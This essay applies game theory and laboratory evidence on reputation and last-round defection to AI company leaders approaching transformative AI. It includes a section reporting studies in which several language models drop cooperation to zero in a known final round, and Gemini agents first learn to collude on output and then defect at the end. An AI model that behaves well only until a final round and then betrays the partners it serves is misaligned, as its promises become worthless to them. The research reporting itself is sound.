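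The trust game shows that AI companies could behave well until near the end if their partners think some leaders are honest no matter what. It does not prove that they will. Whether partners think this depends on the people involved, and may differ between countries or change after a scandal.

### When the last stake dwarfs the others

Every round of the trust game so far had the same stakes. But a decisive move before transformative AI would be worth far more to the leader than any earlier abuse, and could do society far more harm.

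Suppose that in the last round alone, the leader gains 200 and society loses 99 if the leader abuses trust, while society still gains only 1 if the leader honours it. Society then needs to be 99% sure the leader is committed before it trusts in that round. It needs to be 49.5% sure with two rounds left, 24.75% sure with three, and so on. With a starting belief of 1%, trust is therefore safe until eight rounds remain, instead of seven. So a catastrophic last round that everyone can see coming shortens safe cooperation by only one round.

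The last round changes much more. A leader who has honoured trust every time now enters it with a 99% chance of being committed, yet society trusts only one time in 200. If society trusted any more often, the prize of 200 would be worth waiting for, and every opportunist would behave perfectly until the last round. In this version society protects itself quite well, but it also turns away nearly all the honest leaders.

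That protection disappears if society mistakes the last round for an ordinary one, because it then trusts the leader as usual and unknowingly risks a loss of 99. The prize also improves the leader's conduct beforehand. An opportunist who sees even a 1% chance of reaching a prize of 200 values that chance at 2, and will therefore turn down an earlier abuse that would gain only 1 and end the relationship. A larger prize gives opportunists more reason to behave well while they wait for it. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies when it benefits someone to "cash in on his reputation" after building it through reliable service, and a leader who may reach such a prize has good reason to build that reputation first.

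Good behaviour under small temptations is weak evidence of how a leader will handle a large one. It is weaker still here, because the leader may be resisting the small temptations to keep the chance to act on the large one.

### Patient leaders and fading reputations

Reputation also works in games without a last round if the leader is patient enough. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) studies one long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived partners. Suppose the partners see some chance that this player always takes the action he or she would most like to be committed to. Then in every equilibrium, a patient enough player does almost as well as if the commitment were real. The folk theorem allows both lasting trust and lasting distrust, but this result rules out lasting distrust for very patient players.

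A lecture by Manea (2016), *Reputation*, gives a short proof. Suppose the partners start with a 1% belief that the leader is the committed type, and withhold cooperation only when they think the leader is no more than 50% likely to act honourably. Each time they withhold cooperation and the leader acts honourably anyway, their belief at least doubles. This can happen at most six times, taking the belief from 1% to at least 64%, because a seventh doubling would take it past 100%. A leader who always acts honourably therefore faces at most six rounds without cooperation.

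How much those six rounds matter depends on the discount factor, d. A leader who behaves well gets a higher payoff among people who trust it than among people who distrust it. If d is 0.99, the leader is guaranteed at least 94% of that difference, but if d is 0.5, the guarantee falls below 2%. A leader who thinks the relationship will soon end has a low d, and so has little reason to start building a reputation.

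The result also fits simultaneous games better than the trust game. If society refuses to deal with a leader, it never learns what the leader would have done, so an honest leader may have no way to double that belief. Levine and Fudenberg note that their theorem needs changing when players don't move simultaneously, since partners may then be unable to tell different strategies apart.

Reputation can also fade on its own when others can't observe a player's conduct perfectly. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that such a player cannot permanently maintain a reputation for behaviour that would be against the player's interest in a single round. Partners see only signals of what the player did, such as whether a product worked, and any signal can occur whatever the player does.

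If a company has had a good name for years, skipping one safety test barely harms its reputation. Outsiders see at most a slightly higher rate of incidents, and they may put any one incident down to bad luck. They are also nearly sure by now that the company is committed to safety, so one more incident hardly changes their minds. The same is true the next time the company skips a test. But over many such lapses the incidents form a pattern, from which outsiders eventually learn that the company was never committed.

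This result is less worrying for two reasons. First, Cripps and colleagues show that a reputation can last indefinitely when partners see every action, since a single lapse then gives the player away. Second, a reputation can take a long time to fade. A very patient player may benefit from it for so long that, judged from the start, its eventual loss hardly matters, which is why the result does not contradict Levine and Fudenberg. But AI companies are much closer to the case with imperfect signals, because outsiders see their products and published reports and much less of what happens inside. Reputation might therefore already be a weak restraint on some of them well before any endpoint.

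Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need something to renew people's doubts about a player's type, such as the possibility that it changes over time. A new chief executive would renew those doubts about a company, because they may be a different type from the old one. Partners would then watch closely again, and a lapse would again have serious consequences.

### Telling the types apart before the end

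Good conduct is evidence of commitment only if an opportunist might have acted differently. Suppose society thinks there is a 1% chance that a leader is committed, then sees the leader resist a temptation. If every opportunist would have resisted it too, the estimate stays at 1%. It rises to about 2% if half of them would have given in, to about 9% if nine in ten would have, and to 100% only if all of them would have.

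Opportunists may give themselves away by accident. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), honest players never lose a clean record, while strategic players sometimes do. An older player with a clean record is therefore more likely to be honest than someone picked at random. If an opportunist slipped in one round out of twenty, 90 clean rounds would raise society's belief that a player is honest from 1% to about 50%. Real executives get tired, angry and overconfident, so we can probably learn more from their records than the pure pooling model implies. But a leader waiting for an enormous prize has good reason to slip less often than most.

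Impatience helps in a similar way. If d is below one half in the trust game, an opportunist abuses trust at the first opportunity, because getting 1 now and 2 in the next round is worth less than getting 2 now. Kreps and Wilson found that a sufficiently impatient chain gives in to the first firm that enters. So a leader who expected the relationship to end soon and passed up a real chance to profit from betrayal has given much better evidence of trustworthiness than one who expected to be in business for decades. This is true only if the leader had no larger prize to wait for.

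Partners can also choose the stakes. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, studied a prisoner's dilemma played twice, in which the total stakes are fixed but can be divided differently between the rounds. If some people are willing to cooperate with those who probably will too, it helps to start small, because a betrayal in the first round then does little damage and warns the victim before the second. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2019), in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, add that the second stake should be larger, "but not too much larger". An opportunist will give up a small gain to reach a very large one, so cooperation in the first round would then reveal nothing about whom to trust in the second. Governments that gradually give AI companies more freedom are running a similar test, which stops working if the last step is enormous.

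A committed leader will struggle to stand out by making sacrifices, such as delaying a profitable product or paying for expensive outside inspections, because an opportunist has more to gain from being trusted. In the last round of the game with unequal stakes, trust is worth 200 to an opportunist and much less to a committed leader who honours it, so the opportunist would match any sacrifice the committed leader would make. Giving up the *ability* to abuse trust can set a committed leader apart, because the opportunist would lose the 200 and the committed leader would lose little or nothing.

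Open conflict also sorts people, but by toughness. Kreps and Wilson analyse a game in which a chain and a single entrant each think the other may be tough, and both lose by fighting. A weak player may fight for a while to look tough. In the continuous-time version, any weak player will have given in by a certain date before the end, so if the two are still fighting then, each knows that the other is tough. A long dispute between an AI company and a government could similarly reveal which of them will hold its position despite heavy losses. But an opportunist who badly wants power might hold out as long as an honest leader would, so we may learn little from the dispute about what the company's leader would do with society's trust.

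The most informative episode would be one in which a leader wrongly believed the last round had come and passed up a large gain from betraying others. An opportunist would have no reason to do that, since they would see no future in which a good reputation could help them. However, outsiders would have to know what the leader believed at the time, and a leader who knew outsiders were looking for such episodes could stage one.

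## What people do when they know the last round

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a leader believes the last round has come. Experimenters avoid this problem by telling volunteers how many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma they will play with the same partner. They pay the volunteers according to their scores, then give them new partners and start again. Many people cooperate at first and stop before the end, although backward induction implies that nobody should cooperate at all.

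Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed the raw data from five earlier studies, which covered 340 people in 15 sessions, and ran a new experiment with 212 students at New York University.

In the new experiment, each player earned 51 points a round if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. In the easy version, a lone defector earned 63 and the victim 22. In the hard version, the defector earned 87 and the victim 5, so defecting was more tempting and cooperating was riskier. Each student played 20 or 30 games, which were either all four rounds long or all eight. The table shows how many cooperated.

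| Game | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |

The payoffs and the length of the game had a large effect on cooperation in the first round, but almost none in the last. In nine of the eleven versions of the game covered by the earlier studies, cooperation in the last round was 12% or less by the final game people played. The exceptions were a version with a small temptation to defect (23%) and a study in which people played only two games (27%).

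People might defect in the last round only because they expect their partner to. Embrey and colleagues cite two experiments designed to test this explanation, by Reuben and Suetens (2012) and by Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014). Both found that people cooperate mainly for strategic reasons, so they stop when cooperating can no longer benefit them in later rounds.

### Cooperating up to a chosen round

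With practice, most players settle on what Embrey and colleagues call a threshold strategy. A player using one picks a round, cooperates until then, and defects from that round on. If either player defects earlier, the player using the strategy defects for the rest of the game. Threshold strategies include always defecting (a threshold of round 1) and never defecting first (a threshold beyond the last round).

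Beginners are less consistent and often return to cooperating after a defection. In the earlier studies, the share of play that fitted a threshold strategy rose from 52% in the first game to 79% in the last. In the new experiment, it rose from 60% to 85%.

The best reply to a partner who will defect from round 5 is to defect from round 4. Once most people use thresholds, each has a reason to defect a little earlier than the others, so players can discover backward induction one step at a time without working through the argument. In the easy eight-round game, among pairs who got past the first round, the most common round for the first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

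This helps explain two results that seem to conflict. Selten and Stoecker (1986) had people play 25 games of ten rounds. Players planned to defect earlier as they gained experience, as unraveling predicts, with the average intended round falling from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the last. Andreoni and Miller (1993) had people play 20 games of ten rounds and found that defection came later with experience. The average round of first defection rose from 1.5 in the first game to 5.5 in the last.

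But many of Andreoni and Miller's players were still learning to cooperate. Only 36% cooperated in the first round of the first game, compared with 86% in the last game. As these early defections became less common, the average first defection came later, even though last-round cooperation fell from 14% to zero. Embrey and colleagues give the example of a player who always plans to cooperate for four rounds but at first follows this plan only 60% of the time. As the mistakes stop, the player's first defection comes later on average, although the plan has not changed.

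Selten and Stoecker's figures start at the thirteenth game, when players had already had some practice. They measure players' intentions, which Selten and Stoecker inferred partly from the players' written comments. Selten and Stoecker could not infer an intention for every player in every game, so some of the fall from 9.2 to 7.4 may reflect changes in which players they counted.

Both kinds of learning appear in the easy eight-round game. Cooperation across all rounds rose from 48% in the first game to 61% in the eighth, then fell to 52% by the thirtieth. An experimenter who stopped after eight games would have concluded that experience makes people more cooperative.

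### Why people cooperate more in longer games

In the earlier studies, 13% or 14% of people cooperated in the first round of their final game when games had two rounds, about a third did when games had four, and 63% to 93% did when games had eight or ten. A common explanation is that people struggle to reason backwards through many steps. Embrey and colleagues tested another explanation, that a longer game makes cooperation more valuable.

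They measure payoffs in units of the gain from mutual cooperation, R − P, with mutual cooperation worth 1 per round and mutual defection 0. The temptation, g, is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and the loss, l, is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. Suppose a player considers only two plans for a game of H rounds, always defecting or following Grim, the rule of cooperating until someone defects. The player thinks the partner will follow Grim with probability p and otherwise always defect.

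- Following Grim earns H against another Grim player and loses l against a defector, for an average of pH − (1 − p)l.
- Always defecting earns 1 + g against a Grim player and nothing against a defector, for an average of p(1 + g).

Grim is therefore at least as good when

p ≥ l/(H − 1 + l − g).

To justify cooperating in the easy eight-round game, a player needs to believe there is at least a 19% chance that the partner will follow Grim. In the hard four-round game, the player has to be certain of it. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the hard eight-round game and the easy four-round game require the same belief, about 41%. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between these two games, although it should have been higher in the eight-round game if long games encouraged cooperation because backward induction is difficult.

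This suggests that length matters mainly because it changes the value of future cooperation. For an AI company and its partners, a few valuable dealings could support as much initial trust as many minor ones. But the formula doesn't explain behaviour in the last round, where defecting always has the higher payoff.

Cooperation also depends on how quickly players can respond to each other. Friedman and Oprea (2012) compared ordinary eight-round games with a version in which players could change their moves at any moment. Cooperation was much higher in the continuous version, because a player who defected could not exploit the partner for long.

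### Where unraveling might stop

Thirty games are too few to show whether cooperation eventually disappears, so Embrey and colleagues built a simulation by fitting a learning model to each student's choices. A simulated player starts with beliefs about which strategies others use, and after each game gives more weight to the strategy that best matches what the last partner did. The player tends to choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff, with some random variation, and sometimes makes mistakes carrying it out. These mistakes can become rarer with practice.

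In three of the four versions, simulated cooperation soon fell below 10%. In the easy eight-round game it declined much more slowly. First-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after long experience, although by the thousandth game only 20% cooperated in round 4 and 1% in round 8. To check whether the students in this game were more cooperative people, the researchers simulated the same students playing with the hard payoffs. Cooperation then fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games, so the payoffs explained most of the difference.

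In the laboratory, players learned to defect earlier and earlier only after repeating the whole game many times with new partners, and the approach to transformative AI will happen only once. This suggests that defection near a recognised end is much more likely than a collapse of trust long before it, although AI companies might learn faster than the students in the experiments by watching what happens to their rivals.

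### Testing for committed types

In the theory of Kreps and colleagues, a small chance of meeting someone committed to a strategy such as tit-for-tat can make selfish players cooperate until near the end. Andreoni and Miller tested this by sometimes pairing people with a computer that played tit-for-tat. In one group, each player had a 50% chance of facing the computer. In another the chance was 0.1%, and a third group played ten-round games only against other people. A fourth group changed partners after every round, so its members could not build a reputation.

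People cooperated most when they had a 50% chance of facing the computer, and least when they changed partners every round. By the end of the experiment, more than half of the players in the three groups with ten-round games cooperated for at least six rounds, but fewer than 10% cooperated in the last round. The theory predicts this pattern. But people cooperated about as much with a 0.1% chance of facing the computer as with no computer at all, so it isn't clear that they respond to very small probabilities as the theory predicts. Players may also have suspected that some of the people they faced were naturally cooperative.

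Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015) studied a game in which one player moved first in each round. People cooperated more when the first mover was shown how the second mover had behaved in an earlier experiment. This result is hard to explain with the standard theory, because the information should have reduced uncertainty about the second mover's type, and with it the opportunity to build a false reputation. Cox and colleagues suggest that players decide how long to cooperate based on what they expect their partner to do, without thinking about how the partner reasons about them.

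Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) ran the largest test of whether committed types exist, reported in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They recruited 113 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to play 20 ten-round games a day for 20 consecutive weekdays in August 2015. The 94 who finished played an average of 375 games each. In each round, a player earned 5 points if both cooperated, 3 if both defected, 7 for defecting alone and 1 for cooperating alone.

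The first defection moved earlier for about a week, as it had in Embrey and colleagues' experiment, and then stopped moving. Between 15% and 20% of games had no defection, even in round 10. This requires both partners to be willing to cooperate to the end. If 40% of people are willing, both partners will be in 16% of random pairs (0.4 × 0.4).

Individual records gave almost the same figure. In at least 80% of their games from day 7 on, 36 of the 94 players used the strategy of never defecting first. They kept to it even though they earned significantly less than the others on every day after the first. In a survey at the end, 33 of these 36 said they had cooperated throughout and resisted the temptation to defect first. Other players gave up on cooperating to the end. One reported starting out cooperative but, after being cheated repeatedly, defecting in the last round, then in the ninth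 and finally in the eighth.

Mao and colleagues simulated how this minority affected everyone else. When all the simulated players were self-interested, cooperation unraveled back to the first round. When 40% never defected first, most of the others waited until round 8, 9 or 10 to defect, and this lasted at least 4,000 games. The minority had to make up about 10% of players to prevent complete unraveling. That is much more than the 1% that, in theory, protected trust for most of the trust game. However, the simulated players played a different game and learned from experience rather than reasoning about reputations.

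The forty percent figure probably overstates how many people would cooperate in a true last round. Each game's last round ended play with that partner only for the moment, and players could guess that they would meet the same people again, anonymously, over the following days. In the survey, some players said cooperation was rational because the experiment was so long, and they might well have defected if no more games had followed. Others mentioned fairness, guilt or concern for the other player, which are better reasons to expect restraint at the end.

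### An online world about to disappear

A different kind of evidence comes from ArcheAge, an online fantasy game in which thousands of players fight, trade and build in a shared world. Its developer ran a trial version for about 11 weeks, from December 2011 to February 2012, and then deleted every character and possession. Penalties for bad behaviour therefore lost their force as the end approached. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 275 million records of actions by 81,174 players.

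ArcheAge allowed some fighting between players, but treated killing a member of one's own race as murder and penalised it. Compared with permitted kills, murders were common at first, became less so, and rose again in the last third of the trial. Still, only 334 players committed a murder in the final two weeks. Some of them had been violent throughout, while one group committed far more murders near the end than before.

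Kang and colleagues also compared people who played until the world closed with people who quit earlier. For each player, they identified activities whose frequency on the last day was more than two standard deviations above that player's average, then ranked activities by how consistently they increased. Killing other players ranked sixth among the early quitters but 48th among those who stayed to the end. The stayers sent more messages, traded more and formed more groups, and the mood of public chat stayed slightly positive.

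Neither group faced the game's penalties on its last day, so a lack of punishment cannot by itself explain why only the quitters became more violent. Kang and colleagues suggest that the quitters had lost their attachment to the game, while the stayers still felt some loyalty to it. The quitters also left while others kept playing, whereas the stayers all left together. If attachment explains the difference, a leader who has come to despise regulators and rivals might be more dangerous near an endpoint than one who still values their good opinion.

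But the players chose whether to quit, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The end also wasn't entirely final, because the developer later ran further trials and launched the full game, where players could meet again. Nobody lost anything outside the game except time and effort.

A much more common response in both groups was to stop investing. On their last day, people completed fewer quests and did less to develop their characters, since they would have no time to enjoy the results. Most final-period effects in this world were therefore neglect, and only a small minority attacked others. This is somewhat reassuring, but even one such person could do serious harm if they controlled a decisive move.

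### From volunteers to executives

The stakes in the laboratory were tiny. In Embrey and colleagues' experiment, defecting against a cooperator in the last round gained a student between 4 and 16 cents. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, it gained about one cent, judging by players' average earnings. Across all the versions that Embrey and colleagues examined, the gain from defecting ranged from 0.44 to 4 times the per-round gain from mutual cooperation. A decisive move before transformative AI could be hundreds of times more valuable than an ordinary period of trust, so we cannot extrapolate from these results to estimate how leaders would respond.

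Small stakes could lead us to underestimate or overestimate how often people would defect when the stakes are large. If people will defect for a few cents, a vast prize should tempt them more. But defecting did very little harm, costing the victim about 20 cents at most, and everyone knew it was a move in a game. Someone who takes 10 cents from an anonymous stranger in an experiment may have no wish to betray colleagues or seize power.

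Practice also matters, since between 14% and 26% of the students still cooperated in the last round of their first game, compared with 9% or less in the last round of their thirtieth. Leaders will have had no such practice, so the first game may be the better comparison. But they do have advisers. Kagel and McGee (2016) had pairs of teammates discuss and choose each move together, and found that these teams defected earlier than individuals did and that their cooperation unraveled faster. The teams tried to defect one round before their opponents, but rarely considered that the opponents might be planning the same thing.

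Executives also act under their own names and can face prosecution, while the volunteers were anonymous and their partners could punish them only by defecting. Executives may also differ from students in character, in ways these experiments did not measure. The results make it likely that many leaders would notice a last round and be tempted to defect, but we can't infer from the results what share would do so if the harm were large and the victims identifiable.

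Both players in these experiments also knew when the game would end, whereas a leader might recognise the last round before anyone else did.

### AI agents in round ten

People increasingly use AI agents to negotiate and trade for them, and these agents may treat a last round differently from the people they represent. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models. The tests included 7,668 ten-round sequences of cooperation games, in which the instructions told the models how many rounds they would play. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

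| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | under 1% |

The change in cooperation between rounds 9 and 10 is more informative than the overall level. All of these models except GPT-5 Nano played only against simple programs, some of which always defected, so even a generally cooperative model would often have had reason to retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 5% of the time after a defection. Its cooperation didn't fall in the last round, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell to zero.

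Affonso suggests that the newer Claude models may treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but acknowledges that they may just not apply backward induction. The results combine ten games, including one about whether to visit a crowded bar, in which the selfish choice depends on what others do. Cooperating in the last round of that game would not be a sacrifice, so 57% is an imprecise measure of willingness to give up a gain. Most models in the table also played each game only once against each program.

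Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, saw cooperation decline more gradually in a small demonstration with Google's Gemini. Two agents played firms that each chose how much to produce, and over time they learned to limit output to raise their joint profit. One agent then produced somewhat more in round 9, and in the final round it chose the amount that was best for itself alone.

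These findings are about AI agents, so they aren't evidence of how the people who run AI companies would behave. They also may not apply to newer models. Affonso found that average cooperation fell from 50% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8% to 57% between two generations of Google's Gemini Flash models. A company that relied on an agent to keep its promises in a last round would have to test each new version.

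## Uncertain endpoints and short AI timelines

A student in the last round of an eight-round game knows that the game is ending, but nobody in the AI industry knows when transformative AI will arrive. Company leaders and their partners have only forecasts, and serious forecasters disagree by more than 20 years. Whether an unknown end protects cooperation depends on how the risk of an ending changes over time and on who knows about it.

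### Doubt about the future works like impatience

Suppose a leader values a payoff next year at 95% of the same payoff today, and each year there is a chance h that the relationship with society ends before the next year begins. The discount factor is then

d = 0.95(1 − h).

A leader keeps their commitments as long as g ≤ v × d/(1 − d). The largest temptation that the leader's standing can outweigh is therefore worth d/(1 − d) years of standing.

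| Yearly chance that the relationship ends | Largest temptation that standing outweighs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19 years of standing |
| 5% | 9.3 years |
| 10% | 5.9 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 0.9 years |
| 90% | 0.1 years |

Restraint falls most with the first few percentage points of risk that the relationship will end. A 5% yearly risk removes about half of the restraint an endless relationship would provide, while a rise from 50% to 55% removes only about two months' worth.

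If the yearly risk h stays constant, a leader faces the same choice every year. A leader whose reputation is worth more than the gain from betrayal this year will be in the same position next year, and so will still be behaving well when the end comes. A constant risk can be high enough that reputation never restrains the leader, but it doesn't give the leader a reason to behave well at first and then betray in the final round.

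### A risk that rises

People who expect transformative AI soon usually think the yearly chance of its arrival is growing. If that chance is 10% in the coming year, 30% the year after, and 50% in each later year, a leader's reputation now outweighs a temptation worth up to 1.9 years of the benefits of good standing. A leader who assumed the chance would stay at 10% would put that limit at 5.9 years.

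Bernheim and Dasgupta's *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons* (1995) studies games in which the chance of another round approaches zero but never reaches it. Benoît and Krishna explain that in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, cooperation then unravels completely, because everyone can foresee a time when future rounds will be worth too little to sustain cooperation.

The result changes if players can cooperate by degrees. Suppose mutual restraint of degree x is worth x a year to each side, and cheating gains only x². (Small sacrifices often have this property, because a player loses very little by moving slightly away from selfish behaviour.) When x is 0.1, cheating gains 0.01 and another year of restraint is worth 0.1, so a one-in-ten chance of another year is enough to deter cheating. When x is 0.01, a one-in-a-hundred chance is enough. Players can therefore keep cooperating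 to a smaller degree as another year becomes less likely, as long as some chance of it remains.

This works only if the future doesn't shrink too fast. If p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are the chances of continuing from each year to the next, Bernheim and Dasgupta's condition is that the sum

ln(p₁)/2 + ln(p₂)/4 + ln(p₃)/8 + …

must not run off to minus infinity. That is a lenient test. A continuation probability that halves every year passes it. One that is squared every year fails, going from 0.9 to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03.

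Some of an AI company's commitments to its partners are matters of degree, such as how much it discloses and how long it tests a model before release. We might expect those commitments to weaken gradually as the perceived end approaches. A decisive move is much more like the two-choice dilemma, since a leader either attempts it or doesn't, and the theory doesn't predict a gradual decline in cooperation in that dilemma.

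### A latest possible date

Suppose nobody knows when the end will come, but everyone knows it will come by 2040. Backward induction then works from 2040 just as it does from a known last round, even if the chance of reaching that year is one in a thousand.

It is hard to believe that people behave that way. Every laboratory game with a random ending also has a latest possible date, because the volunteers know that the session must end eventually. Reinhard Selten and co-authors raised this objection to such experiments in 1997, according to *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015). Volunteers cooperate in these games anyway. In theory, a few players committed to cooperating would also be enough to confine the damage to the years just before the latest possible date.

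### A date that people know but don't know they share

Backward induction requires common knowledge of which round is last. *A note on uncertainty and cooperation in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Samuelson, 1987) shows that players' private information about a finite game's length is enough to make cooperation possible.

Players may be able to cooperate even when they are almost certain how long the game will last. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games*, considered players who always know the number of rounds to within a small margin and almost always know it exactly. They also know that the others know this, and so on for many levels. If the game is long enough, cooperation is possible as long as this shared knowledge stops at some level. For example, players in a 1,000-round game could have a 99% chance of knowing its length exactly, with that knowledge shared ten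 levels deep, and cooperation would still be possible if 1,000 rounds were long enough for Neyman's theorem to apply. In an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the margin of error is a single round.

*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) models two partners who can each work or shirk. Working might, for example, lower a partner's own payoff by 1 and raise the other's by 3. Each partner privately learns the round in which they will leave, and the game ends when the first one leaves.

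Ann knows that she will leave after the next round. She will shirk in that round, because Bob can't retaliate afterward. If she also shirks now, Bob will stop working. If she works now, Bob will work next round too, unless it is his own last round. Working lowers her payoff by 1, and Bob's work raises it by 3. With a 90% chance that Bob is staying longer than she is, working now brings her 2.7 on average, which is more than the 1 she gives up. So she works now, then shirks next round while Bob, who suspects nothing, is still working.

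Unraveling stops after one step because Bob doesn't know which round will be the last. With these payoffs, cooperation can last until the final round if the chance of another round is at least one third. Salmi finds the same threshold when neither partner knows their own leaving date.

Transformative AI, though, might end dealings for everyone at once. Salmi allows for this by including a probability that both partners leave on the same date. In the example, the simple strategy of working until one's own last round fails once that probability reaches one half, because Ann then expects Bob to shirk next round whatever she does. A more complicated strategy, in which the partners become unpredictable near the end, can keep them cooperating for most of the game whenever that probability is below 1, as long as the risk of an ending in each round is small enough.

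In *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end*, Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2012) told one volunteer in each pair the true number of rounds and the other a number that was five too low, without telling them whose number was correct. Both players knew that the game was finite and that their partner knew it too. Many kept cooperating beyond the number of rounds they had been given.

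### Insiders who see the date first

In Salmi's model, either partner might be the first to know. In the AI industry it will usually be the company, because it sees its own unreleased models and how fast they are improving.

*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how the evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been gaining points on an internal index about 1.9 times as fast as before (likely range 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the extra speed. The public learned this in November 2026, in a version without the evidence for an important conclusion, that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the change. People inside the company could have noticed the acceleration months earlier. METR's visit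 also shows that outsiders can learn some of what insiders know if a company gives them access.

Such a head start changes a leader's incentives. When the risk that dealings will end is constant and unseen, an opportunist has to choose between betraying now and perhaps never getting a better chance. An opportunist who expects advance notice can behave perfectly until it comes, then betray while everyone else still expects years of further dealings.

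Partners who understood this would worry well before any notice arrived. Suppose society gains 1 in a year when the leader honours its trust and loses L if the leader abuses it, and an opportunist betrays only after receiving notice. If n is the chance that the notice has already come, trust is worthwhile only when

n ≤ 1/(1 + L).

Society can tolerate a 50% chance if L is 1, but only a 1% chance if L is 99. The information gap therefore matters much more when the last betrayal would be catastrophic, which gives a company that wants to keep society's trust a selfish reason to share what it knows.

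Salmi draws nearly the opposite lesson for ordinary employers, who may get better teamwork by telling employees about upcoming changes privately. Secrecy keeps cooperation going in that setting, and at worst one colleague shirks for a round. Secrecy would also keep cooperation going between a society and an AI company, including the cooperation that the company's leader was about to exploit.

### Random endings in the laboratory

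Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested whether people respond to the prospect of future rounds or just to the length of a game. In half the sessions, a volunteer rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on. In the other half, the games had a fixed length equal to the average length of the random ones. The 390 players were students in Los Angeles, and none played two games with the same partner.

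A game with a three-in-four chance of continuing after each round lasts four rounds on average. In these games, 46% of players cooperated in the first round, compared with 35% in games that everyone knew would last exactly four rounds. The gap was much wider in round four, at 35% compared with 11%, because that round was known to be the last only in the fixed-length games. Across all rounds of the random-length games, cooperation was 9% when there was no chance of continuing, 27% when the chance was one half and 37% when it was three quarters.

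Dal Bó also tested two sets of payoffs with different thresholds for restraint. In the first, defecting against a cooperator gained a player 35 points and mutual cooperation was worth 30 points more per round than mutual defection, so the chance of continuing, d, had to be at least 0.54. In the second, defecting gained 25 points and the threshold was 0.45. When d was one half, which met only the second threshold, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set of payoffs and 19% with the second. This is good evidence that the formula captures a real influence on cooperation, though even with the second set, pairs failed to cooperate in most rounds.

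Later results are mixed. Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace (2012) found no significant difference between known, unknown and random endings. But their players always had 22 rounds together before the endings differed, so they had many rounds in which to benefit from cooperating whichever ending they faced. *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* (Anderson, Hicks and Turscak, 2024) reports that two studies of games in which players contribute to a shared pot also found no overall difference. Both studies found some evidence that cooperation holds up better in the late rounds when players don't know which round is last.

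Anderson and colleagues found the same in their own experiment. They put students in groups of four and gave each student five tokens a round to keep or invest for everyone's benefit. All the groups began by investing about half their tokens. Late in games that everyone knew would last 11 rounds, students invested about half a token each. In games with a one-in-six chance of ending after each round, those still playing invested about two and a half tokens each.

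The random games lasted six rounds on average, and investment dipped in round five. Anderson and colleagues suggest that students had worked out the average and treated it as a deadline, then raised their investment again when the game continued. AI company leaders who treated a forecaster's median year for transformative AI the same way might become less trustworthy as that year approached, even if the risk of an ending had not changed.

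### Fast partners and slow ones

A betrayal benefits the betrayer only until the victim responds. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had pairs play a 60-second prisoner's dilemma and varied how often players could change their moves. Once players had some practice, the typical pair cooperated 89% of the time when they could change moves at any moment, 25% when they could move only eight times, and never when they could move only once. In the continuous version, most pairs kept cooperating until the last few seconds. A player whose partner defected typically responded in about 0.6 seconds, so a betrayal earned less than one cent.

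Friedman and Oprea explain the pattern with a formula for players who don't mind losing a very small amount. Mutual cooperation pays 10, a lone defector gets x, mutual defection pays y, and the victim of a lone defector gets nothing. If it takes a fraction τ of the game to respond, the predicted share of time spent cooperating is

1 − √2 × xτ/(10 − y).

For x = 18 and y = 4, the prediction is 96% when players take a hundredth of the game to respond and 47% when they take an eighth. The typical pair reached 89% and 50%, respectively.

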